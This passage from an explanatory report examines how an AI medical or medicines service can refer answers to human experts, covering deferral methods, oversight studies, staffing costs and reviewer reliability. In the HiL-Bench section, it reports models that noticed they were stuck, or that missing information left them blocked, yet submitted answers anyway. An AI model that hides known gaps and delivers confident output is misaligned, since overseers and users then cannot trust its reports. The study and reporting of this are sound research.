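
*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask a person what to do. KnowNo uses a target success rate instead of a penalty for errors, and it applies conformal prediction, the statistical approach behind the claim filter described earlier.

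Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. A language model lists possible next actions as a multiple-choice question and gives each a probability. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is above a cut-off. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks.

KnowNo sets its cut-off from labelled past cases, as the claim filter does. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave the right option. With 99 cases and a 90% target, the method takes the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For a new case that resembles the past ones, the options it keeps include the right one with at least 90% probability. If the person always picks correctly from them, the robot chooses the right action at least 90% of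 the time. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences of actions.

The same method would work when a user asks "Can I take my painkiller with it?" without naming the painkiller. If the model assigns ibuprofen 0.55, paracetamol 0.30 and naproxen 0.10, two options pass the cut-off and the service should ask her which she means. This is much cheaper than a referral because she knows the answer and doesn't need to be paid for it.

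This method suits the pharmacist less well because her answers are not choices from a short list, and she can be wrong, so a good set of options may not lead to a good result. The method also leaves out her fee, so it does not limit the bill. A 95% target might require asking her ten questions a day or five hundred, depending on how well the model separates the options. A service could try several targets on past cases and compare their costs, but it would need the same prices that the referral threshold uses.

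### Consulting an expert without adopting her answer

Standard deferral uses the expert's answer as it stands. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, allow the answer to be corrected first. Suppose a weather model follows daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Its raw forecast may not be worth the fee, but it becomes valuable once the usual excess is subtracted. Their method uses each expert's past answers to choose a correction before asking, then applies it to the new answer. Early on, the correction is poor and makes a useful expert look useless, so the method allows for this before it stops consulting an expert.

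They compared the method with seven others that used answers unchanged, on one synthetic and three weather data sets. On each data set, its total cost, including fees, was 2% to 7% lower than that of the best alternative. On one weather data set, the share of cases in which it consulted an expert fell from 96% to 0.1% as the fee rose fiftyfold.

These "experts" were forecasting models and simulated sensors that gave numbers, and the system received the true temperature every time. Subtracting a fixed amount from a pharmacist's reply would make no sense because she writes in sentences, and the service rarely learns whether her advice was right.

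But the service can still treat the pharmacist's reply as evidence and run the source check on her edited version. If this caught half of the answers she spoils at negligible cost, the spoiling rate would fall from 2% to 1% and the referral threshold from 8% to 7%. If the check does not support her version, the service should show her the passage and let her decide again, because the check is wrong too often to justify overruling her.

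The value of asking the pharmacist also depends on what information she receives. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* treats choosing an expert and choosing what information to give them as one decision. Extra information is worth buying when it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. Suppose that fetching the user's medication record costs $3 and reduces the share of errors the pharmacist misses from 15% to 5%. For an answer with a 24% risk of error, the record reduces the expected loss by $4.80, so the service should fetch it. For an answer with a 10% risk, the reduction is only $2, so the service should not.

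### Saving on training is not saving on referrals

Research on deferral often reports large reductions in the number of expert queries, which can mean queries made during training or queries made once the system is in use. Training a system to choose among several experts normally requires every expert's answer to every training question. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that needs fewer of these answers. For each training question, it picks one expert at random and queries that expert only if the answer would help distinguish between the routing rules still under consideration. The algorithm matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the queries.

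Suppose the medicines service wants to route questions among three pharmacists and has 2,000 training questions. At $10 per answer, standard training costs $60,000 because all three pharmacists answer every question. Collecting only 40% of those answers would reduce the cost to $24,000, a one-time saving of $36,000. The 125 live referrals a day would still cost $1,250, or about $456,000 a year, because the change in training doesn't reduce the number of questions the system sends to pharmacists.

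Even the training saving depends on already having the correct answers and lacking only data on how the experts perform. Many research data sets include the correct answers, but a medicines service would first have to pay someone to establish them.

Live referrals become cheaper if the service gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones, runs a cheaper check before an answer reaches the pharmacist, or gives her material that shortens each review. Anyone who claims to have saved 60% of expert queries should therefore specify whether the experts were labelling training data or answering users.

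### Whether the model can decide for itself

All the rules so far use a separate program to decide on referral. It would be simpler to give the model a way to contact an expert and let it choose when to use it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this at the company Scale AI in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 tasks that models could mostly solve, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, and removed three to five pieces of information in each or made them unclear. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". Others contain contradictory instructions.

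The models could call a tool named ask_human. The "human" was a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a list of the missing items. If a question targeted one of them, the tool returned the missing information, and otherwise it replied that the question was irrelevant. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. These are the results for the database tasks, in percent:

| | Solved with full information | Solved when the model had to ask | Missing items it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
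|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 |

On the software tasks, the models solved 67% to 85% with full information and 1% to 9% when they had to ask.

The drop in solved tasks makes the models look worse at asking than they are, because solving a task requires finding every missing item. A model that independently finds each of four items 61% of the time has a 14% chance of finding all four in one attempt and a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, which is close to Claude's 39.3%. For a referral system, the share of missing items found is more useful, and it was low for the two GPT models on both kinds of task.

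The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. Gemini asked broad questions on the database tasks. Claude often noticed a problem but didn't act on it. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Most gaps became visible only during the work. Claude found 61% of the missing items with access to the database and 11% without it, so asking a model at the start whether it needs help would miss most of them.

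Training can improve how a model asks for missing information. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 120 tasks, giving it 0.3 points for each relevant question, subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and adding a final reward for the share of missing items it found. On 30 new tasks of each kind, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks. Ignoring the final reward, asking a question raises the expected score if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. A service with expensive experts would need a larger penalty, and the experiment doesn't show how the model would behave with one.

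Instructions also make a difference, but the effect varies by agent. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents with and without detailed guidance on asking. With the best guidance, the share of tasks solved rose from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex, but only from 3% to 15% for Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex responded to strong orders to ask, while Claude Code improved more when the instructions forbade it to infer missing details from existing code.

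Newer models score much higher. In June 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Claude Opus 4.7 first, with 27.67% of tasks solved across both kinds. By October, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67, Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32. The October list doesn't name its measure, but it is probably the same one. If so, the claim that no leading model can ask for help well is out of date. But the scores don't show how many questions the models asked, and a model could raise its score by asking about everything. Two thirds of the tasks are also public, so some models may have trained on them.

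The benchmark differs from a medicines service in ways that would remain even if models scored higher. Its simulated human is always available, free and correct by design. Every task has something missing, so the benchmark never tests whether a model can answer without consulting the expert when there is nothing to ask, which is the right choice for 95% of the example service's answers. It also tests only whether a model can detect missing information, so it doesn't cover cases where nothing is missing but the model has wrong information, such as an incorrect starting dose for lisinopril.

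The model's requests for help are still worth using as an extra signal. Suppose the model asks for a pharmacist on 5% of the correct answers that passed the source check, or about 43 a day. If it also asks on 60% of the 20 wrong ones, its requests cover 55 answers, of which 22% are wrong, and referring them saves about $1,320 a day. If it asks on only 15% of the wrong ones, under 7% of its requests concern wrong answers, and the service would do better to ignore them. Referring them breaks even when the model asks on about 19% of the wrong answers. In either case, the service should still refer a flagged answer when the model hasn't asked for help, because the model may be confident in the claim that is wrong.

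## Arranging expert access: staffing, delay and cost

Referring 125 answers a day to a pharmacist helps only if the pharmacist reads them before the users give up waiting. An expert can watch each conversation live, approve each answer before the user sees it, handle only the questions referred to her, or review answers that users have already read. These arrangements differ in how much harm they prevent, and even more in how many hours of expert time the service must pay for.

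### A physician watching every conversation

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested live monitoring of AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical conversations. At a clinic in Boston, 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and history, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. Seven physicians took turns monitoring, with one watching each chat from start to finish over a video call in which the patient shared their screen and the physician's camera and microphone were off.

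The physicians had instructions to stop a chat if they feared immediate harm to the patient or someone else, if the conversation distressed the patient, if they saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. They stopped none of the 100 chats but spoke to the patient in three. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

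If physicians needed to stop 3% of such chats, 100 in a row without a stop would still happen about one time in twenty. The result therefore makes rates much above 3% unlikely but is compatible with 1% or 2%. In the example service, 2% would be 20 conversations a day. After about 50 chats, the team also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow, so for either model alone the same reasoning rules out only rates above about 6%.

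Physicians stop a session only if they notice a problem and think it serious, so errors can occur without a stop, as the wrong operation date did. Still, other evidence from the study is also reassuring. Physicians who rated the transcripts afterwards found an inadequate medication history in one of 98 cases. Of the 44 surveys from doctors who had read AMIE's material before the appointment, one rated it somewhat harmful.

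The patients were fairly low-risk. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, so the study never tested whether AMIE would send a patient to hospital in time. Patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. After every chat, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The study supports a larger trial with similar patients, but it can't show that the physician was unnecessary.

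A physician watching live spends at least an hour for every hour of conversation. Screen sharing required a laptop or desktop computer, and device problems stopped roughly 7% of the enrolled patients from finishing. The physicians told interviewers that they mostly observed once a chat was under way.

### Reviewing messages within 15 minutes

An expert who doesn't have to watch continuously can cover several chats at once. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes three weeks of live use of Mo, a medical assistant in the app of the French health insurer Alan. Mo wrote to patients directly, and a general practitioner (GP) had to rate each message within 15 minutes of Mo sending it. The GP could hide a message, which meant taking over the conversation, and could step in at any other time. When the chat ended, the GP read all of it and wrote to the patient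 to confirm or add to the advice.

Mo classed 640 of 1,566 conversations (41%) as out of scope because they concerned insurance or administration or showed signs of mental distress. Alan offered Mo to about half of the other 926 patients, and 298 completed a conversation with it. The GPs rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages (3.6%) as poor and hid three, apparently before any harm resulted. They found inaccuracies in about 5% of the completed conversations and potentially dangerous ones in a single conversation.

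Fifteen minutes is long for a chat in which Mo's median reply took 0.2 minutes and the patients' took 1.1. At that pace, a conversation with four messages from Mo, about the average, would last five or six minutes and could end before the first rating was due. The arrangement is therefore closer to review after release than to live monitoring, although it is much faster than CataractBot, which averaged 160 minutes. Alan could set a short limit because its GPs were already on duty to answer chats.

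The GPs who judged Mo also ran the service it worked in, and five of the paper's six authors were Alan employees with stock options. Lizée and colleagues leave the effect on physicians' workload to future research. A GP still had to read every message and write to every patient, so any reduction may be small.

### Advice withheld until a physician signs

Approval before release prevents the most harm, because no patient reads advice that an expert hasn't seen. Its obvious drawback is that a conversation would stall at every answer. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, avoid this by separating the interview from the advice. Their version of AMIE, called g-AMIE (the g stands for "guardrailed"), works as follows:

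1. A dialogue agent interviews the patient, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to tell them apart. It then summarises what it has understood, so that the patient can correct it.
2. A second agent checks each message before the patient sees it. If the message contains individualised medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient, the agent rewrites it, with at most three attempts.
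3. After the interview, a third agent writes a note for the physician and a draft message to the patient.
4. The physician reads and edits both, then either signs the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The physician can do her part hours after the interview. Her screen, which the researchers call a clinician cockpit, shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The note follows the common medical format SOAP: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and findings), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan. The researchers interviewed ten physicians while designing the screen and included the full transcript so that users could check the note against it.

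Patient actors played each of 60 invented cases three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three followed the same rule against giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had done the interview.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
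|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individualised advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Messages that the overseeing physician accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as scored by a model | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overall quality after oversight rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The 90% in the first row depends on one evaluator's reading of each interview, and it is hard to judge what counts as advice. When three people labelled earlier AMIE dialogues for advice, they agreed on 80% of the turns. None of g-AMIE's lapses counted as definite advice. In one, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed record of her blood pressure. The human clinicians normally give advice and had no training in withholding it, so their lower scores are weak evidence about their ordinary work.

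The overseeing physicians spent about 40% less time per case than physicians in an earlier AMIE study spent on full consultations by text. This may overstate the saving, because the physicians in the earlier study were new to consulting by chat and may have been slow, as Lizée and colleagues point out. The overseeing physicians also took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the human clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE wrote longer notes. Saving physicians time doesn't shorten the patient's wait, which depends on when the physician gets to the case.

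The physicians' edits did not reliably improve the answers, so a physician's signature on an answer doesn't show that the review made it better. Across all groups, the physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they reviewed. Independent evaluators found that edits improved the diagnoses in 6.7% of g-AMIE's cases and made them worse in 21.7%. Edits tended to improve the recommendations for follow-up and to worsen the choice of tests. Some of this may be regression towards the mean, since a good draft has more room to get worse than to get better. The ratings may also have missed useful edits such as removing invented details, which the physicians did consistently, according to the team's own reading of the cases.

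In interviews, some physicians wanted options beyond signing or asking for a follow-up, such as contacting the patient themselves. A medicines service would need direct contact even more, because its users mostly ask for individual advice. Under g-AMIE's rule, the assistant could collect a user's age and medical history but would have to leave nearly every answer to the pharmacist.

### Experts called on demand

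A service can also buy reviews one at a time from an outside company such as Pearl, which sells them to software developers. According to Pearl's technical instructions, *Deprecated: AI answer verification*, a developer's program sends a question with a setting that requests verification, and a human expert then checks the AI's answer. ("Deprecated" refers to an older name for the setting.) Pearl warns that this may take some time, depending on how complex the answer is and whether an expert is available. The program must either keep checking for the result or give Pearl an address to send it to.

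The page is the seller's own description, so it shows only that such a service exists. It gives no price, typical wait or error rate, so a medicines service would have to ask about these and about the experts' qualifications. It would also need a plan for when no expert answers, such as telling the user after ten minutes to phone a local pharmacy.

Vedadi and colleagues mention ASHABot, a WhatsApp assistant for community health workers in India. When it can't answer a question, nurse-midwives vote on a consensus answer, and their answers also improve the bot's knowledge base. Voting offers some protection against one expert's mistake, but it multiplies the work. If three pharmacists each spent six minutes on every one of the example service's 125 referrals, the work would take 37.5 staff hours a day instead of 12.5.

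### What the pharmacist needs to see

A referral that contains only the draft answer forces the pharmacist to reconstruct the conversation before she can judge it. Hospital staff have a short format for handing over cases, called SBAR: situation, background, assessment and recommendation. Vedadi and colleagues cite evidence that its routine use improves patient safety. For the question about lisinopril and ibuprofen, a referral in this format could look like this:

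| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation | The user asks whether she can take ibuprofen for three days. She is waiting in the chat. |
| Background | She takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. Her age and kidney function are unknown. |
| Assessment | The draft claims that three days is too short to affect the kidneys. This claim is unresolved: the label warns about the kidneys but gives no length of time. |
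| Recommendation | Ask for her age and whether her kidneys are healthy, then approve or correct the draft. |

The full transcript, the draft and the label passage with its version date should be one click away, because a summary can leave out an important detail. In one of the simulated cases, g-AMIE's note missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician who read only the note could not have noticed the omission. The summary should still be short, because many of the physicians' edits to g-AMIE's notes only shortened them.

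The referral should also arrive where the pharmacist is already working. In the Boston study, research staff emailed AMIE's transcript and summary to the doctor, outside the clinic's record system. In 16 of 60 surveys, the doctor had not had a chance to read them before the appointment. Some doctors also found it inefficient to receive them outside their usual preparation time, because they then reviewed the same patient more than once.

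### How many pharmacists the example service needs

Suppose the example service's 125 daily referrals arrive over 10 hours and each takes a pharmacist 6 minutes. That is 12.5 hours of work, so a single pharmacist's backlog would grow by 15 minutes every hour, and a user whose question arrived at closing time would wait two and a half hours.

Two pharmacists have 20 hours between them, but some users will still wait, because referrals don't arrive evenly. A standard queueing model called Erlang C estimates how long. It assumes that referrals arrive at random at a steady average rate, that review times vary randomly around their average (following an exponential distribution), and that nobody leaves the queue. The load A is the number of referrals per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes, here 12.5 × 0.1 = 1.25. With n pharmacists, and n greater than A, the probability that a user has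 to wait is

P = X / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aⁿ⁻¹/(n−1)! + X), where X = (Aⁿ/n!) × n/(n − A).

The mean wait, including users who don't wait, is P × T/(n − A), where T is the average review time. With two pharmacists, X is 2.08 and P is 2.08/(2.25 + 2.08), or 48%, so the mean wait is 0.48 × 6/0.75, or 3.8 minutes.

| Pharmacists | Users who wait | Mean wait | Users a day who wait over 15 minutes | Pay at $100 an hour |
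|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly all | grows all day | most | $1,000 |
| 2 | 48% | 3.8 minutes | 9 | $2,000 |
| 3 | 16% | 32 seconds | fewer than 1 | $3,000 |

With two pharmacists, a user gets her answer about ten minutes after the referral, including the 6-minute review. A third pharmacist would save users a total of about seven hours of waiting a day, at roughly $145 per hour saved. That expense is hard to justify for questions about storing a cream, but easier to justify if a user is about to take a tablet.

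Waits in busy hours are longer than a whole-day average suggests. If referrals arrive at 17.5 an hour during a long evening peak, instead of 12.5, the mean wait approaches 20 minutes with two pharmacists but is 1.6 minutes with three. The service should therefore schedule the third pharmacist only for the peak.

Keeping waits short means paying pharmacists for some idle time. Two pharmacists together earn $2,000 for 125 reviews, or $16 per review, although the six minutes of work in each review costs only $10. At $16, the referral threshold rises from 8% to over 11%, still well below the 24% error rate of the flagged answers. The pharmacists could use their 7.5 spare hours to review up to 75 released answers, as long as they put these aside when a referral comes in.

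### Comparing the costs

The same method gives the cost of the other arrangements. For live watching, suppose each of the 1,000 answers belongs to a separate ten-minute chat.

| Arrangement in the example service | Work a day | Pharmacists on duty | Pay a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching every chat live | 167 hours | at least 17 | $17,000 |
| Approving every answer before release | 100 hours | 11 | $11,000 |
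| Reviewing every answer after release | 100 hours | 10 | $10,000 |
| Reviewing flagged answers on demand | 12.5 hours | 2 | $2,000 |

Approving every answer before release would take eleven pharmacists, one more than reviewing every answer afterwards. The extra pharmacist is needed because users are waiting, and the mean wait would still be about four minutes. Reviews after release can wait until a pharmacist is free, so they need no spare capacity.

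Automatic checking is far cheaper than expert review. GPT-5.4's verdicts on every claim cost $43 a day, which would buy 26 minutes of a pharmacist's time at the rate Huang and colleagues paid. They still recommend sending low-confidence, high-stakes cases to medical experts.

A thorough automatic check can cost almost as much as one by a person. A pharmacist who reads an eight-claim answer in six minutes costs $1.25 per claim, compared with $1.16 for the DeepFact search agent, though she can't research each claim as thoroughly in that time.

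The cost of a cheap check depends mostly on how many pharmacists are needed to handle its referrals. If it produced 395 false alarms a day instead of 95, as the sentence-level error rate on MedExpert would imply, there would be 425 referrals. The service would then need five pharmacists, at $5,000 a day, and users would still wait about five minutes on average. A better check saves money by reducing the number of pharmacists needed. On the earlier assumptions, running the search agent on flagged claims costs $145 a day and leaves 46 referrals, which one pharmacist can handle with a mean wait of about five minutes. This saves $1,000 a day in pay, but one more wrong answer a day reaches users, at an assumed cost of $200.

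### When to ask a busy expert

Every referral delays the ones behind it. With two pharmacists on duty, one extra referral adds an average of about 16 minutes of waiting in total, 4 for the user who asked and 12 for the users behind them. If an hour of a user's time is worth $30, that delay costs about $8. The pharmacists' pay for the day is already fixed, so the delay is the main cost of one more question, and it rises steeply as the queue grows.

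*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses this problem with a mathematical model. Several AI agents work on separate tasks, and each lacks one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search existing records for that information or do other parts of its task. It can also send a question to a person whom all the agents share. That person is available in any period with probability a and answers at most one question at a time. While its question waits, the agent can keep searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer.

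Suppose the records contain the missing fact with probability p, and a search finds it with probability α if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

This chance falls with every failure, because failures suggest that the fact isn't in the records. For an agent that has asked its question and has no other work, another search is worthwhile while the person is unavailable if

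q(k) × (h + w/a) > c.

Here c is the cost of a search, h the cost of the person's time to answer, w the cost of waiting one period, and 1/a the average number of periods until the person is available. In one of the paper's examples, p is 0.6, α and a are 0.5, h and w are 1, and c is 0.1. The first search has a 30% chance of success and the fifth about 4%, and the agent should give up after five failures.

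Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with other work to do can have more reason to ask a person early than an agent without any. The person can answer while the agent does that work, whereas searching first would delay it. In another of their examples, one extra unit of work raises the chance that the person ends up answering from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw questions can also increase the person's workload while lowering the total cost, so the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses an expert's time.

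In the ibuprofen case, the assistant could refer the question to the pharmacist as soon as the source check fails to settle the claim about the kidneys. While waiting for a reply, it could ask the user for her age and kidney function and search the leaflets again. The pharmacist would then have the missing details when she opened the case.

The best order for answering questions depends on the whole queue. In the paper's example, question A is urgent, but a search has a 75% chance of settling it, while question B is less urgent and a search has only a 10% chance. If these are the only two questions, the person should answer A first. If a third question arrives that only she can answer, she should start with B, because the agent will probably settle A by searching while she works, which leaves her free for the third question. Sorting the queue by a risk score for each question can't produce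 this change of order.

Wang and colleagues propose a scheduling rule that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible and was 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules, such as always asking. They also tested the rule with language-model agents that chose suppliers. When searches were expensive and the person was rarely available, it cost an average of 11.2% less than a version that ignored the delay to other tasks, but this was over only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely. When searches were expensive and the person was always available, the two versions cost the same.

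In the model, every answer and every successful search is correct. A pharmacist can be wrong, and a second search may turn up an outdated leaflet, so withdrawing a referral is riskier in practice than in the model. A service could let the assistant withdraw storage questions when it finds a supporting passage, but keep dose questions in the queue.

The same caution applies to changing the referral threshold with the workload. Wang and colleagues mention that OpenTable, the restaurant-booking company, can adjust the escalation thresholds of its customer-service agents when staffing is tight. In a medicines service, raising the threshold at busy times would release riskier answers when most people are asking. It would be safer to keep the threshold for dangerous drugs fixed and let lower-risk questions, such as those about creams, wait.

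## How reliable experts are as checkers

The referral threshold and daily costs above depend on the assumptions that the pharmacist misses 15% of the errors she reviews and turns 2% of correct answers into wrong ones. Studies of experts doing comparable work suggest that the 15% figure is optimistic. There is much less evidence on the 2% figure.

### Specialists working without help

Rein and colleagues (2023) built *GPQA*, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options, although they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question. Searching did little to replace training in the subject, which is a good argument for sending a medicines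 question to a pharmacist instead of a careful non-specialist. But the specialists also got about a third of the questions wrong, and excluding clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards raises their score only to 74%.

In *DeepFact*, the study behind the search agent described earlier, Huang and colleagues tested experts on checking statements rather than answering exam questions. The experts were doctoral students with first-author publications in fields such as public health and control theory. Each expert wrote six research questions in their specialty, and AI systems wrote reports on them. The expert then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking and judged about 40 sentences from each.

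Nearly a quarter of these sentences were hidden tests with known answers. For most of the tests, the researchers had inserted an error into a genuine sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or removing a qualifier. The others were narrow statements that the researchers had confirmed in the cited source. The experts knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

Working alone, the experts judged 87 of the 143 test sentences correctly (60.8%). Since 120 of the sentences contained a planted error, somebody who rejected every sentence would have scored 84%. Only 23 sentences had no planted error, so the experts wrongly rejected at most 23, and the rest of their 56 mistakes were missed errors. They therefore missed between 33 and 56 of the planted errors, or 28% to 47%. This is two to three times the rate assumed for the pharmacist, and the experts had reported high confidence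 in their verdicts. Checking a dose against a leaflet is easier than checking a claim against a scientific literature, so a pharmacist may well do better on doses, though I would not expect the same on rare interactions.

### Ruling on disputes

The same experts' accuracy on the test sentences rose from 60.8% to 90.9% over three further rounds, reaching 80.4% after the first and 85.3% after the second. In each round, a search agent gave its own verdict on every claim, with its evidence. Where this differed from the current verdict, the expert compared the two and decided whether to change the current one. Huang and colleagues told the experts that either verdict could be wrong. Each new round used a stronger agent.

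The published percentages for the first of these rounds convert to the following numbers of claims.

| Before the ruling | Claims | Expert right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and agent both right | 64 | 64 |
| Expert wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Expert and agent both wrong | 16 | 0 |

After seeing the agent's evidence, the experts accepted 80% of its good corrections and resisted 83% of its bad ones. But they corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the agent had wrong. An expert who rules only on disagreements can't fix errors she shares with the agent, so the gain depends on the two making different mistakes.

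The rise to 90.9% is weaker evidence about live review. The experts saw the same claims up to four times, and no comparison group rechecked them without an agent, so some of the gain may have come from looking again. The last agent ran on GPT-5, a much stronger model than the first agent's GPT-4.1, so the later gains partly reflect the better model. Building the set of 944 claims also took over 400 hours of expert time, or about 25 minutes per claim, while a pharmacist who reads an eight-claim answer in six minutes has 45 seconds for each.

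The experts had also formed their own view before they saw the agent's, whereas a pharmacist who opens a referral usually reads the draft first.

### Starting from the model's answer

An experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) gave reason for optimism, because laypeople who questioned an unreliable model did better than either laypeople or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tried to reproduce this result with harder questions and failed. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Someone who knows that a model is usually right may start by believing it and then interpret everything else to fit that belief.

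In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They guessed first, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, knowing that it was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have scored higher by copying its answers.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did significantly better on the questions the model got wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so the result needs replicating. If it is replicated, a referral should include both the draft and the best case against it.

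The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to test its answer. The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it got 74%. Accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even where those answers were wrong. Paying for correct answers didn't obviously help either. A later batch of participants could earn $15 for each one, and those without the list still scored 74%.

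Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 data and found that, on the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. One possible explanation is that participants answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise deferred to the model. But the conversations may simply have been longer on harder questions, and deferring in this way doesn't explain the gains on the long story. Still, it could explain why the hopeful result disappeared when the questions were too specialised for participants to know any of the answers.

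None of these participants were specialists in the subjects, so the studies provide little direct evidence about pharmacists. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A pharmacist should therefore help most where she has information that the model lacks, such as the user's kidney function, and least where she can only reread the same leaflet the model used.

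### Physicians given wrong advice

Professional training does not prevent over-reliance on AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

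| | Unaltered advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so if physicians did as well as usual on the other half, their reasoning score fell by about 28 points where the advice was wrong. Some of that drop comes from losing good advice. The comparison group received correct recommendations and no group worked without recommendations, so the trial doesn't show how many physicians would have reached the right diagnosis on their own, or how many abandoned it because of ChatGPT's errors.

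The pharmacist in the example service has one advantage over these physicians because she knows from the flag that something may be wrong. But the flag points to a particular claim, and in the clinicians' test of source checks described earlier, the reason for the flag didn't match the real error in 10 of 48 flagged sentences. A pharmacist who resolves the flagged claim and trusts the ones marked "supported" would miss such errors.

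### Disagreement, fatigue and narrow expertise

Competent reviewers may disagree with each other or with their own earlier verdicts. Huang and colleagues asked their experts to judge claims again about a month later, showing them every agent's verdict and reasons, and the experts repeated their earlier decision 92.7% of the time. In a separate test on scientific claims, experts compared the case for the agent's verdict with the case for the published label on 17 disputed claims, and were not confident enough to decide 7 of them.

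Agreement is higher when reviewers share a written standard. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), two physicians graded diagnoses against a detailed scoring guide, and their scores had a correlation of 0.91. A service can also write down what counts as a material error, for example by stating whether "take with food" is an acceptable simplification of a longer instruction. This makes verdicts more consistent, but two reviewers with the same blind spot can still agree on a wrong verdict.

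Experts also become less accurate as the work goes on, as they did in the pilot for *DeepFact* when the reports grew longer and the decisions ran into the hundreds. Huang and colleagues responded by sampling the most important and riskiest claims instead of asking for a verdict on every sentence. A pharmacist who handles half of the example service's 125 daily referrals reads about 500 claims a day. Most will be easier to check than claims from a research report, but the service should still send her fewer low-risk claims if it wants her to give the dangerous ones her full attention.

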